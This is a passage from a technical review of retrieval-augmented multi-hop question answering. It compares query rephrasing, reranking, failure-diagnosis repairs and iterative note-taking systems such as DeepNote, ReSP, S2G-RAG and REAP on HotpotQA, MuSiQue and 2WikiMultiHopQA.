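| MuSiQue, reranking | 51.8% | 60.9% | 60.3% | not tested |
| HotpotQA, rephrasing | 48.1% | 57.1% | 53.2% | 55.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, rephrasing | 78.8% | 78.7% | 78.9% | not tested |

On MuSiQue, the detector gave the full benefit of searching everywhere with about half as many extra searches, 1.3 per question instead of 2.65. The three ways of choosing where to rephrase differ by at most one point, too little to rank them. The perfect detector did no better than the real one, which suggests that knowing exactly which passages are missing doesn't help much if a rephrased query rarely finds them.

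Rephrasing improved the MuSiQue score by 3.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.2. But in a side experiment the paper also reports, the unmodified system scored 48.1% on the same number of MuSiQue questions, 3.8 points below the 51.9% in the table. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which casts doubt on the rephrasing gain because it is about as large. The reranking gain of 8.5 points is large enough that the difference doesn't put it in doubt.

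On HotpotQA, searching at every hop raised the score by 9.0 points, while searching only at hops flagged by the detector raised it by 5.1. The gap arose partly because the detector had been trained on MuSiQue and flagged only 30.7% of HotpotQA hops. Retraining it on HotpotQA increased the gain from flagged searches to 8.7 points. When Contriever replaced BM25 as the retriever, flagged searches gained 3.5 points on MuSiQue and 10.0 on HotpotQA.

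It is harder to explain why 2WikiMultiHopQA showed no gain. Mo and colleagues suggest that the first search was already sufficient for most hops, because the questions concern well-known people and works, and that most of the detector's alarms were false. Yet a detector retrained for this benchmark flagged 54.1% of hops and matched GPT-4.1-mini's labels 97.4% of the time. By those labels, about half of the hops did lack the fact they needed, but the system still answered nearly four fifths of the questions correctly. Perhaps another search had little to add because the system relied on parametric knowledge, or because GPT-4.1-mini was too strict in labelling these passages.

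### Which failures the extra search fixed

The gains on MuSiQue came from cases where the gold passage had been missing. In those cases, accuracy rose by 8.6 points with rephrasing and 25.3 points with reranking. When the system had the passage but the passage lacked the fact, accuracy fell by 0.5 points. The lack of improvement is expected, because for nearly all of those hops no other passage in the collection contains the fact.

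Rephrasing also helped more on questions with more flagged hops. With no flags, it added 0.4 points to an accuracy of 68.7%. With four flags, it added 17 points to an accuracy of 8.5%. That group had only 47 questions, however, so the gain amounts to about eight more right answers.

A much simpler warning sign, a low BM25 score, did nearly as well as the trained detector, and by one measure better. Mo and colleagues flagged every hop whose best BM25 score was below the median, and the number of these flags on a question predicted wrong answers slightly better than the number of detector flags. Combining the two methods worked best. They did not test whether searching again at low-scoring hops would raise accuracy as much.

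### Passages that ranked too low

Reranking gained more than twice as much as rephrasing. When the reranker recovered a gold passage, BM25 had already ranked it between 4th and 20th for the sub-question, so the query was good enough but the system had read too few of the results.

Some of the gain may come instead from reranking's replacement of poor passages with better ones, which could help even when the gold passage was already there. Mo and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of giving the model all 20 candidates. But the 25.3-point rise was specifically for missing passages, so recovering them probably accounts for most of the improvement.

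Different queries explain why this seems to conflict with the earlier result that going further down the list found almost nothing. *ReSCORE* sent the whole multi-hop question again, and a question that never names Raymond Carver will not rank his biography 3rd or 15th. Mo and colleagues searched with sub-questions, which can name the bridge entity once an earlier hop has found it. Evidence is also more likely to be missing from the top three results than from the top eight.

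Another test in *ReSCORE* fits this explanation. It fetched 100 passages for each whole question and reordered them by how likely a language model would be to write the question after reading each passage. Reordering raised recall in the top eight passages only from 47.1% to 47.9% on MuSiQue, but from 61.7% to 65.9% on HotpotQA, where questions have just two hops.

A second version ranked passages by how likely the model was to give the correct answer after reading them, and recall fell sharply. For example, one question asked when the studio behind *Toy Story* released its first film after Disney bought it. The answer is 2006, so an article on the 2006 FIFA World Cup outscored the gold passages because it contained that number. Using both scores together raised MuSiQue recall to 55.7%, so the list did contain some gold passages. However, this ranking requires the correct answer, which a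 running system doesn't have.

So the two repairs suit different stages of a search. While the bridge entity is unknown, the system needs a new query, and retrieving a longer list rarely helps. Once the query names the right entity, looking further down the list and reranking may help more than rewording the query again.

### When extra passages do harm

Searching again takes time and adds text to the prompt. Irrelevant text can cause the model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly.

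Searching can lower a model's accuracy on questions it could already answer from memory. In *Skill-RAG* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, answered 65.7% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly from memory and 59.3% after one search. On Natural Questions, its accuracy fell from 42.7% to 40.7%. One search raised accuracy by about 5.5 points on both HotpotQA and MuSiQue, where the model knew less. Newer models may be less easily distracted by search results.

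Mo and colleagues found signs of the same harm within multi-hop questions. On three-hop MuSiQue questions, rephrasing at every hop lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while rephrasing only at flagged hops raised it by 2.1 points. They argue that unnecessary passages at one hop caused the model to make mistakes at later hops. The reranking results support this, since reranking adds little text (it keeps only three candidates) and did no harm overall when done at every hop.

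The evidence is still thin. The 2.1-point loss amounts to 16 of the 760 three-hop questions and could be due to chance. Two-hop questions did better with a search at every hop, and four-hop questions gained about equally from both approaches. If extra text were the main problem, four-hop questions should have suffered most, because they accumulate the most passages. Perhaps they were missing so many facts that most of the extra searches were needed.

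Extra searches can also drift off topic, especially when a system copies a lot of its earlier text, including any mistakes, into the next query. In an example from Wei, Li and colleagues, the question was when the new *My Hero Academia* film would come out. The first search found the North American release, but the official answer refers to the Japanese premiere. Probing-RAG, an earlier system, built its next query by joining the text it had so far, and the results were about a Japanese rock band. Its third query drifted even further.

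### Matching the repair to the failure

Different failures need different repairs, so a system might do better if it first identified what went wrong. Rathee and colleagues observe that many systems follow a fixed sequence of steps, with no explicit rule for choosing among reranking, rewriting and searching again. Two systems from 2026 were designed to supply such a rule.

Skill-RAG begins with a failure detector that reads the model's internal activations instead of the retrieved text. Small neural networks, one for each of the later layers of the model, learn from past questions to predict whether the current answer is right, and the system averages their predictions. It checks once before any search and again after each one. If the answer still looks wrong, the language model reads its own failed attempt and chooses one of four actions:

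- rewrite the query, when its wording doesn't match the documents
- split the question, when it combines several facts
- search for one specific missing detail, when the query is too broad
- give up, when the fact seems to be out of reach

For the *My Hero Academia* question, it rewrote the query to search for the film's Japanese release date and found the answer, July 5, 2018.

Wei, Li and colleagues compared Skill-RAG with Probing-RAG, which also reads the model's activations but doesn't choose between repairs. On 500 questions from each dataset, accuracy rose from 13.9% with Probing-RAG to 20.0% with Skill-RAG on MuSiQue, and from 38.9% to 52.5% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The gains in exact match were much smaller, from 7.6% to 7.8% and from 26.6% to 28.9%. Gemma got 44.5% right on 2WikiMultiHopQA without searching, so part of the improvement there only recovered accuracy that Probing-RAG had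 lost. The paper doesn't compare Skill-RAG with a version that always rewrites the query, so it's unclear how much the choice of repair contributed.

Doctor-RAG works on complete failed runs. A small model, trained on diagnoses written by a larger one, names the type of error and the step where it first occurred. The system keeps everything before that step and redoes the rest. Jiao and colleagues distinguish four types of error across 3,131 failed runs on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue:

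| Error | Repair | Share of failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong form | Rewrite the answer | 12% | 39.5% |
| Enough evidence, wrong reasoning | Reason again from the same passages | 13% | 24.1% |
| Sound query, evidence not returned | Rewrite the query at least three ways and fetch more passages | 52% | 17.1% |
| Misdirected query | Make a new plan and search again from that point | 22% | 13.1% |

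About three quarters of the failures involved missing evidence, and the system repaired only about 16% of those. But with Qwen3 8B it repaired 20 to 23% of all failures, compared with 10 to 17% for a complete rerun, and it usually took less than half the time.

These figures look better than they would in practice because the diagnosis model sees the correct answer and the system repairs only answers already known to be wrong. When an answer is in the wrong form, the system also writes at least ten versions, and the repair counts as successful if any of them matches. Such repairs are unrelated to retrieval but make up almost a quarter of all the system's successes.

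Diagnosing the error correctly seems to matter less than the design suggests. The small model chose the wrong type of error in 587 cases. When Jiao and colleagues repeated those repairs with the larger model's diagnosis, the success rate rose from 17.2% to 19.8%, or about 15 more questions. Most of the misdiagnoses confused sound queries with misdirected ones, whose repairs overlap because both send new queries. The 17.2% is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives the repair rate for misdiagnosed cases as 10.5%.

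When evidence is missing, distinguishing a bad query from a weak retriever appears to help only a little. It matters more to determine whether the evidence is missing at all, because a new search does not help a model that has misread the passages it already has. A running system would have to determine this without the correct answer, using signals such as the retrieved text or the model's activations.

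## How iterative note-taking works

A system that searches several times needs to keep track of what it has read. If it leaves every retrieved page in the prompt, the text soon becomes too long. Maheshwary, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting LLM Reasoning with Dynamic Notes Writing for Complex QA*, gave a search agent the top five Wikipedia pages for each query. On two sets of hard multi-hop questions, the accumulated pages exceeded the model's maximum prompt length for 79 to 89% of questions. Note-taking systems instead carry a much shorter text from one search to the next, and the model extends or rewrites it as it reads.

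### What a note does

A note can compress what the system has read and keep the bridge entity's name available for the next query. It can also record which facts are still missing. At the end, the model usually answers from the note instead of the passages.

On HotpotQA, Maheshwary and colleagues' note-taking model condensed about 130,000 tokens of Wikipedia per question into 321 tokens of notes, a ratio of about 400 to 1.

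Iterative note-taking probably has benefits beyond shortening the text. Astaraki and colleagues also gave their models all the ideal evidence for each chemistry question at once. The models got some questions wrong this way but answered them correctly when they searched step by step and kept a partial answer. Length was probably not the main problem, because many of these questions had only 150 to 800 tokens of evidence. The researchers think that the partial answer helped by keeping each search in line with the reasoning so far. Their comparison can't isolate this effect, because the models also wrote more text before answering when they worked step by step.

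Three other kinds of text resemble notes. A chain of thought is the model's reasoning written out in steps. It can carry a bridge entity forward, as the sentences in IRCoT do, but it mixes facts from the passages with facts from the model's memory, and the model doesn't normally correct it later. A search history lists past queries, which helps the system avoid repeating them, but it doesn't include the results. A one-time summary condenses the results of a single search. Chain-of-Note, a method from 2023, is an example of this last kind. Its notes assess how relevant and reliable each retrieved document is, but it searches only once, so the notes can't guide another query.

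### DeepNote step by step

DeepNote, Wang and colleagues' system, keeps one note in ordinary prose and tries to improve it after each search. Let q₀ be the original question, R(q) the passages retrieved for query q, and N* the best note so far. The first note becomes the best note automatically:

$$N_0 = \mathrm{Write}(q_0, R(q_0)), \qquad N^* = N_0$$

Each later round t then has three steps:

$$q_t = \mathrm{Ask}(q_0, N^*, q_1, \dots, q_{t-1})$$

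$$N_t = \mathrm{Update}(q_0, N^*, R(q_t))$$

$$N^* \leftarrow N_t \ \text{ if } \ \mathrm{Better}(q_0, N^*, N_t) \text{ is true}$$

Write, Ask, Update and Better are four prompts to the same language model. When the rounds end, the model answers the question from a fifth prompt, which contains the question and N* but no passages.

The first prompt is an instruction to write a coherent paragraph with everything in the passages that could help answer the question. Wang and colleagues kept this instruction loose because notes with predefined topics often did not match what the search had found.

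Ask produces two new questions per round. It receives the earlier queries because the model otherwise tends to repeat nearly the same query when a problem remains unsolved.

In the update step, the model is instructed to add useful content that the note lacks, using the passages' original wording. This is meant to keep the model's parametric knowledge from entering the note over several rounds.

Better has the model compare both notes and judge whether the new one is a significant improvement. The criteria are key information about the question, completeness, detail and practical usefulness. If the new note only adds redundant material, the system discards it and keeps the old one.

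The process ends after T rounds or F rejected updates, whichever comes first. The main experiments used T = 3 and F = 2, so every question got two or three more rounds after the first search. Each round takes three model calls, and the first note and the answer take one each, for a total of 8 to 11 calls per question, compared with one call for a plain system that searches once.

### The Neighbors question, note by note

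Wang and colleagues print DeepNote's full run on "What city was the author of Neighbors born in?", with T = 3 and F = 1. The table paraphrases the queries and notes:

| Round | Queries | Note | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | The original question | The author of the short story "Neighbors" is Raymond Carver. The document does not give his birth city. The story appeared in *Esquire* in 1971 and later in several collections. | Yes, automatically |
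| 1 | What is Raymond Carver's birth city? Where was Carver, the author of "Neighbors", born? | The author is Raymond Carver. He was born in Clatskanie, Oregon, a mill town on the Columbia River. The story appeared in *Esquire*. | Yes |
| 2 | Where was the author of the collection *Will You Please Be Quiet, Please?* born? In which city did the author of "Neighbors" grow up? | The author is Raymond Carver. The retrieved documents do not give his birth city. The story appeared in *Esquire* and in collections from 1976, 1989 and 1993. | No |

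The rejection in round 2 used up the one failure allowed, so the system answered "Clatskanie" using the note it had kept after round 1.

The first note contained Carver's name and a remark that the birth city was missing, and the next search needed both. The prompt had asked only for useful information, so the model added the remark on its own. DeepNote has no separate place to record missing facts, and another model might leave them out.

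Round 2 was unnecessary because the note already contained the answer. DeepNote checks only whether the latest search improved the note, not whether the note answers the question. The new queries were also worse than the previous ones because they described Carver instead of naming him.

The update in round 2 then lost the birthplace, which the model had found one round earlier, even though the previous note was in its prompt. If DeepNote had kept this new note, it would have had to answer without the birthplace and would probably have replied that it had no information.

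### Notes that only grow

Most other systems add to their notes without rewriting them. *Retrieve, Summarize, Plan* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes ReSP, which keeps two lists. After each search, the model summarizes whatever supports an answer to the whole question and adds the summary to the first list. From the second search onward, it also tries to answer the current sub-question and adds the sub-question and its reply to the second list. For the Neighbors question, the first list might contain "Raymond Carver wrote 'Neighbors'" and the second "Where was Raymond Carver born? Clatskanie, Oregon".

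If the model can't answer a sub-question, it outputs "No", which stays on the second list as a record of the failed search. The planning prompt tells the model not to repeat earlier sub-questions. One HotpotQA question asks about Rachelle Amy Beinart's role in a film that follows a group of rebels on a mission. A search for her name found nothing. IRCoT kept returning to the name, while ReSP switched to asking which film it was. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether the switch led to the right answer.

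Maheshwary and colleagues' method, NotesWriting, takes notes on one page at a time. For the current query qₜ and each retrieved page dᵢ, a note-taking model writes

$$r_i = \mathrm{Notes}(q_t, d_i)$$

and the main model sees these notes instead of the pages. Developers can add this step to existing search methods. It worked best with ReAct, in which the model alternates between writing a thought and choosing an action, such as a search.

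The formula leaves out the original question, so the note-taker has no information about what later hops will need. Suppose the query is "Who wrote Neighbors?" and one of the pages is Carver's biography. The note-taker might record his name but leave out his birthplace, because the query is only about the author. If a later hop needed the birthplace, the system would have to search for the biography again. The benefit of the formula is that an error in an earlier note can't directly affect the new one.

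*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) builds notes from sentences copied word for word from the retrieved documents. The system splits the documents into numbered sentences, a language model returns only the numbers of the useful ones, and a program copies those sentences into the note. The model can choose badly, but it can't misquote or invent evidence. On HotpotQA, the system achieved an exact match of 43.3% with copied sentences, compared with 36.9% with summaries written by a model.

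Copying brings back the problem of sentences such as "He won the Academy Award", which mean little out of context. The system therefore labels each sentence with its article's title. It also prompts the model to choose sentences that make sense on their own, and to include a neighboring sentence when needed.

### Gap lists

S2G-RAG is also the clearest example of a system that records what is missing. Before each search, a small model reads the question and the copied sentences and judges whether they are enough for an answer. If not, it writes a gap list, in which each item has four fields. For the Neighbors question, an item after the first search might look like this:

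| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Category | attribute |
| Target | Raymond Carver |
| Slot | birth place |
| Description | The city where Raymond Carver was born |

The system appends the target and slot of the first item to the original question, so the next query would be "What city was the author of Neighbors born in? Raymond Carver birth place". The judge must name an entity in the target field, which should reduce the number of queries that ask about "this author". Queries built from these fields gave a slightly higher exact match than queries built from a free-text description of the gap (43.3% against 41.5%).

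In a real run, a HotpotQA question asked whom Fredric Rieders testified against, describing the person as a killer of up to 60 patients who was serving three life terms in Florence, Colorado. The first gap item had "Fredric Rieders" as its target and "testified_against" as its slot, and the search found Michael Swango. The judge still required evidence for the prison sentence, so its second item was for the length of Swango's sentence. The next search confirmed the three life terms and the prison near Florence, which verified the correct name already found by the first search.

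The judge writes a new gap list each time instead of editing the old one. An item should disappear once a copied sentence supplies the missing fact, but it can also disappear because the judge omits it by mistake.

*REAP* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a plan for the same purpose. It splits the question into sub-tasks at the start and records which depend on others. For a question about the birthday of the performer of "Week Without You", the first sub-task is to find the performer and the second is to find that person's birthday. The unfinished sub-tasks serve as the gap list. Once the search identifies Miley Cyrus, the system writes her name into the second sub-task.

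REAP stores what it finds in a separate list of facts. Each entry has a statement, the text that supports it, the model's reasoning, and a label for how fully the statement answers the sub-task. If the answer is only partial, the planner first checks whether it is good enough for the steps that follow. If it isn't, the planner either rewords the query or replaces that part of the plan. Without a label for partial answers, a system would have to treat a useful clue as either a full answer or a failure.

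| System | What it keeps | Revises earlier text? | Record of missing facts | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNote | One prose note | Yes | Only if the model mentions them | Too many updates fail, or it reaches the round limit |
| ReSP | Two lists of summaries and answers | No | Sub-questions answered "No" | The model judges the lists sufficient, or after 3 rounds |
| NotesWriting with ReAct | Notes on each page | No | None required | The model gives an answer, or it reaches the step limit |
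| S2G-RAG | Copied sentences | No | Gap list, rewritten each time | The judge finds the evidence sufficient, or after 4 searches |
| REAP | Plan and facts list | The plan only | Unfinished sub-tasks | The plan is complete |

### When to stop

If a system stops searching too early, it answers without all the evidence it needs. Searching for too long wastes time and risks damaging the notes, as in round 2 of the Neighbors run. These systems decide when to stop by checking whether the last search helped, whether the evidence is sufficient, or whether they have reached their search limit.

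DeepNote stops when searches no longer help, but a search may succeed even if the previous one failed. In the run on the 2WikiMultiHopQA question about where Anna of Pomerania's father died, the first search found nothing about Anna. The second found only the father of a different duchess, Sophie of Pomerania, so DeepNote rejected the update. The third identified Anna's father as Bogislaw XIII, and the last found that he died in Stettin. This run allowed two failures. The limit of one used for the Neighbors question would have ended it before DeepNote had identified her father.

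Tests of different failure limits also suggest that the stopping rule saves searches but doesn't make the answers better. With Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, and up to three rounds, accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 45.8% with one failure allowed, 50.0% with two and 51.2% with three. Allowing three failures is the same as having no stopping rule, because three failures can't occur before the third round ends. The differences are also uncertain. With one failure allowed, raising the maximum number of rounds from two to three lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, which is most likely noise.

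After each search in ReSP, the model must say "Yes" or "No" to whether its lists answer the question completely and without inference. On HotpotQA, ReSP searched an average of 1.24 times per question. Every question gets at least one search, so ReSP must have stopped after the first search on at least 76% of them. A single search often misses one of the two gold passages, so the model probably said "Yes" too soon in many cases.

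S2G-RAG's judge more often makes the opposite error. In a test on HotpotQA by Li, Zou and colleagues, the judge called the evidence insufficient in 31.6% of cases even though the search had returned every gold article. In 6.4%, it called the evidence sufficient even though an article was missing. The paper labels both figures as shares of all questions. In a similar test, the search found every gold article for 52.7% of questions, so the judge may have recognized fewer than half of the complete sets.

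However, some of these apparent errors may be correct verdicts. The comparison counts retrieved articles, but the judge receives only the copied sentences. If the system retrieved Carver's article without copying the sentence about his birthplace, "insufficient" would be correct.

Every system except REAP also has an explicit limit on searches or rounds, and many questions reach it. *Finding What Matters* (2026) tested an iterative system with a limit of four steps. On most questions, the system either stopped at the second step or ran to the fourth. It stopped at the third on relatively few, which suggests that it usually finds the evidence quickly or not at all.

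Setting the limit at one search per hop would not work well either. When GPT-4o-mini used NotesWriting on HotpotQA, 31% of its correct answers took fewer searches than the number of pages the question required. One search can return two useful pages, and the model may already know one of the facts. Questions it answered wrongly tended to take more searches than those it got right, so a long run may indicate an unreliable answer.

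When the budget runs out, S2G-RAG answers from whatever evidence it has collected, even if its judge has just rated that evidence insufficient. It could instead use that judgment to abstain.

### How notes go wrong

A note can lose a detail. Each rewrite is a new chance to do so, and the earliest facts go through the most rewrites. Suppose that a system finds one fact per search for a question with n hops, rewrites its note each time, and keeps any given fact with probability c. The first fact has to survive n − 1 rewrites, the second n − 2, and so on. The chance that all of them reach the final note is

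$$c^{\,(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1} = c^{\,n(n-1)/2}$$

With c = 0.95, this is 95% for two hops but 74% for four. DeepNote's comparison step lowers the risk by rejecting some of the bad rewrites. Systems that only add to their notes avoid this loss, but they can still miss a fact when they first read the page. *DualRAG* (2025) tries to prevent such misses by prompting the model to keep information that doesn't seem related to the final answer, because a later hop may need it.

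A guess recorded in a note can also affect later searches and the final answer. One HotpotQA question asks which team a 1986 World Cup player represented in the 1982 Scottish League Cup final. DeepNote's first search found nobody who had played in both. In its note, the model made what it called "an educated guess" that Hamish McAlpine of Dundee United had played in the World Cup. It then searched for Dundee United's World Cup players and for McAlpine. These searches neither confirmed the guess nor ruled it out, so DeepNote rejected both updates and kept the first note, with the guess in it. It answered "Dundee United", but the correct answer is Celtic.

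The comparison step couldn't catch this error because it only checks whether a new note is better than the old one, and the first note isn't compared with anything. The model had also marked its guess as unconfirmed, but the final prompt instructed it to give only the answer, so the user never saw the warning.

The prompts may encourage guesses. ReSP's summary prompt asks for a passage that supports "the given prediction" about the question but doesn't supply a prediction, so a model could easily make one up. *DualRAG* instead tells the model not to speculate about missing information and to keep entity names exactly as they appear in the documents. A gap list is compatible with these instructions because it names a missing fact without trying to fill it in. Copied sentences and REAP's supporting snippets protect better against guesses because someone can check them against the source.

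Even accurate notes can lead the search toward the wrong entity. One question asks for a national historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. S2G-RAG's first search found two villages there, Cold Spring and Nelsonville. The next gap list included only Nelsonville, and the one after that focused on a club building there. The search never returned the article on the expected answer, the Valhalla Highlands Historic District. The judge rated the evidence insufficient every time, but the system ran out of searches and answered "Cold Spring Historic District". All of its copied sentences were genuine. The question is also rather ambiguous, and someone who didn't know the expected answer might well have accepted this one.

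A system can reduce this risk by following several candidates, as the tree-shaped search in *Tree of Reviews* does. When a sub-task has more than one valid answer, REAP runs a copy of the remaining steps for each, which would have kept both villages as candidates. *CIRAG* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores the evidence as fact triples and keeps several plausible chains of them. When the triples aren't enough for the final answer, the system goes back to the supporting sentences and then to the full passages, so it can still recover details that the triples left out.

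A stronger model doesn't necessarily take better notes. When Jiang and colleagues replaced ReSP's 8B summarizer with a 70B model, F1 fell from 38.3 to 34.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and hardly changed on HotpotQA. The larger model included more information that looked related but didn't help, which disrupted the planning and the answers. Both models date from 2024, and clearer instructions about relevance might have prevented the problem.

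### Training models to keep notes

Most of these systems rely on prompts, but Wang and colleagues trained two small models to write and rewrite DeepNote's notes. For each training example, a model produced nine versions of a first note, a query or an updated note, with different amounts of randomness. GPT-4o-mini then picked a good version and a bad one. The researchers used 6,000 of these pairs for direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to produce the better output of each pair. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 54.6% for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 50.6% to 49.0% for Qwen2.5 7B.

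Training covered only the first note and the first update, so it included no notes that had been rewritten several times, which are more likely to have lost details. An update counted as a good example if GPT-4o-mini judged that it added knowledge, whether or not it led to the right answer. This could teach a model to add information to its notes even when it doesn't help answer the question.

Li, Zou and colleagues trained only the judge that writes S2G-RAG's gap lists. They ran the system on training questions, saved the copied sentences after each search, and had GPT-4o-mini label whether they were sufficient and what was missing. The resulting 2,804 labeled examples included the repeated and irrelevant sentences that build up in real runs. Training a 3B model on these examples raised exact match on HotpotQA from 39.2% to 43.3%.

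*RECON* (2025) separates note-taking from searching. It builds on Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning, which normally adds every retrieved passage to its prompt in full. In RECON, a second model, trained beforehand to summarize, condenses each set of results to about 580 characters before it is added to the agent's prompt. The agent never rewrites these summaries, so it can't drop a fact from them, but its prompt still grows with every search.

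## Do iterative notes raise accuracy, and is it the notes that do it?

Systems that keep notes across several searches answer more multi-hop questions correctly than systems that search once. The improvement is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the notes, because these systems also run more searches, read more passages and write more text before they answer.

Write A_one for accuracy with one search, A_again for accuracy with repeated searches and no notes, and A_notes for accuracy with repeated searches and notes. The total gain then has two parts:

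$$A_{\text{notes}} - A_{\text{one}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{again}} - A_{\text{one}})}_{\text{searching again}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{notes}} - A_{\text{again}})}_{\text{notes}}$$

This split is fair only if both repeated-search systems make about the same number of searches, read the same text and do a similar amount of reasoning. Otherwise, it attributes the effect of the extra work to the notes.

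### From one search to several

Wang and colleagues tested DeepNote, which rewrites a single prose note after each search, on 500 questions from each benchmark. Each score below is the average of accuracy, F1 and exact match. "First note only" means the system searched once and answered from a note on the results. "One more round" adds a set of new queries and one attempt to update the note.

| Model and benchmark | One search | First note only | One more round | Full DeepNote |
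|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 45.4 | 47.7 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.3 | 46.1 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MuSiQue | 11.8 | 15.3 | 22.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, HotpotQA | 46.8 | 44.5 | 56.6 | 60.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 45.0 | 38.5 | 59.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MuSiQue | 12.8 | 13.1 | 25.8 | 30.2 |

The full system beat a single search by 11.7 to 20.1 points, far more than chance would explain. Two smaller models also improved on every benchmark.

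The first note accounts for little of this gain. With GPT-4o-mini, it supplied 20 to 27% of the total. With Llama 70B, it made answers worse on two benchmarks, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 53.6 to 51.0. A faithful note on one search can't add evidence that the passages lack, so it helps only when the benefit of removing irrelevant text outweighs the loss of any useful evidence it omits.

A better one-time note can raise accuracy more than DeepNote's first note does. Chain-of-Note, which assesses each document from a single search, averaged 49.9 on HotpotQA, 49.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 19.7 on MuSiQue with GPT-4o-mini. Its gains were 38%, 44% and 61% of DeepNote's, which still leads by 5 to 11 points.

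Most of the remaining gain came in the first extra round, when the system could search for the bridge entity by name. Stopping after that round kept 79 to 94% of the full gain with GPT-4o-mini and about three quarters with Llama 70B. Later rounds added 0.7 to 5.2 points. So repeated revision, which distinguishes an iterative note from a one-time note followed by a second search, made a fairly small difference. It might matter more on longer chains, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge they did not study.

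### Searching again without notes

Wang and colleagues also ran two other systems that search repeatedly, ReAct and RAT, with GPT-4o-mini. ReAct keeps no notes apart from its thoughts. RAT drafts its reasoning first, then revises it step by step using retrieved text.

ReAct can stand in for repeated searching without notes, which gives rough values for both parts of the gain:

| Benchmark and measure | One search | ReAct | DeepNote | Gain from searching again | Further gain with notes |
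|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 44.0 | 56.0 | 56.8 | 12.0 | 0.8 |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 40.0 | 40.4 | 50.2 | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy | 40.4 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 23.2 | 2.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match | 39.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | −3.6 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue, accuracy | 10.6 | 27.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 | −2.2 |
| MuSiQue, exact match | 7.6 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 | 1.8 |

Accuracy and exact match lead to opposite conclusions. Repeated searching explains nearly all of the gain in accuracy, with notes adding an average of 0.4 of the 17.6 points. ReAct and DeepNote differ in accuracy by 4, 13 and 11 questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. But notes account for most of the gain in exact match on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA.

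The likely reason is that ReAct gave longer answers. On 2WikiMultiHopQA its accuracy was 28 points above its exact match, compared with 14 points for DeepNote, whose last prompt tells the model to give only the answer. A system doesn't need notes to follow that instruction. The paper's reported 10.2-point lead over earlier methods is the gap in average score on this benchmark, so it depends heavily on how the systems worded their answers. The looser accuracy measure may err the other way by giving a wordy system credit for some wrong answers.

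RAT beat DeepNote on every MuSiQue measure, averaging 26.6 against 24.8, but scored lower on HotpotQA (51.3 against 57.1) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (50.3 against 60.8). RAT is a poor control for notes because it keeps revising a draft, which is much like a note. ReAct is also an imperfect control, because its thoughts can carry a name such as Raymond Carver into the next query. Comparing DeepNote with ReAct therefore tests whether a separate note is better than thoughts and full passages.

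It is also unclear how much each system searched. Wang and colleagues plot the number of searches for DeepNote under different limits but give no matching counts for ReAct or RAT. DeepNote sends two queries per round, for a total of five to seven per question including the first search. If ReAct sent fewer, even the small accuracy gains in the table could come from extra searching.

### The same search method with and without notes

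Maheshwary and colleagues ran a more direct test by adding their note-taking step, NotesWriting, to existing search methods. Besides HotpotQA, they used FRAMES and FanOutQA, two harder sets of questions that draw on many Wikipedia pages, and MultiHop-RAG, which uses about 600 news articles. The table shows the results for ReAct, with accuracy as judged by GPT-4 and token counts in thousands per question:

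| Benchmark and model | Accuracy without notes | Accuracy with notes | Tokens without notes | Main model's tokens with notes | All tokens with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini | 56.4% | 64.0% | 26 | 9 | 139 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 52.6% | 67.4% | 49 | 8 | 117 |
| FRAMES, GPT-4o-mini | 31.1% | 52.3% | 67 | 16 | 293 |
| FRAMES, Llama 3.1 70B | 26.8% | 57.6% | 85 | 13 | 206 |
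| FanOutQA, GPT-4o-mini | 12.9% | 28.0% | 116 | 17 | 376 |
| FanOutQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 8.7% | 26.1% | 113 | 15 | 280 |
| MultiHop-RAG, GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 70.6% | 188 | 46 | 114 |
| MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% | 73.0% | 180 | 47 | 123 |

Notes raised accuracy in all eight comparisons, with slightly fewer searches on the three Wikipedia benchmarks. But on those benchmarks the two versions received different text. Full pages would have overflowed the prompt, so plain ReAct was given the first paragraph of each page and could then open a page's first ten passages or look up a phrase. The note-taking version was given all five pages in full. Some of the gain must come from facts that plain ReAct never received.

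The main model's token total fell by 65 to 87% on the Wikipedia benchmarks, but the main model and note-taker together processed 2.4 to 5.3 times as many tokens as plain ReAct. The system could still be cheaper to run if a small model took the notes, but in these tests the same model did both jobs.

In the conference version of the paper, *Augmenting LLM Reasoning with Dynamic Notes Writing for Complex MultiHop QA*, Maheshwary, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) themselves attribute the gain to "scaling the amount of ingested information". On this view, notes help because they let a model with a limited prompt draw on far more text.

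MultiHop-RAG is the exception, and provides the best evidence that the notes themselves raise accuracy. The note-taker read about 11,000 tokens of news per search. If plain ReAct had added that much to its prompt after each search and reread the whole prompt at every step, it would have used roughly the 188,000 tokens recorded for it. So both versions probably read the same articles. The version with notes used about a third fewer tokens in total but was 6.4 points more accurate with GPT-4o-mini and 11.6 points more accurate with Llama.

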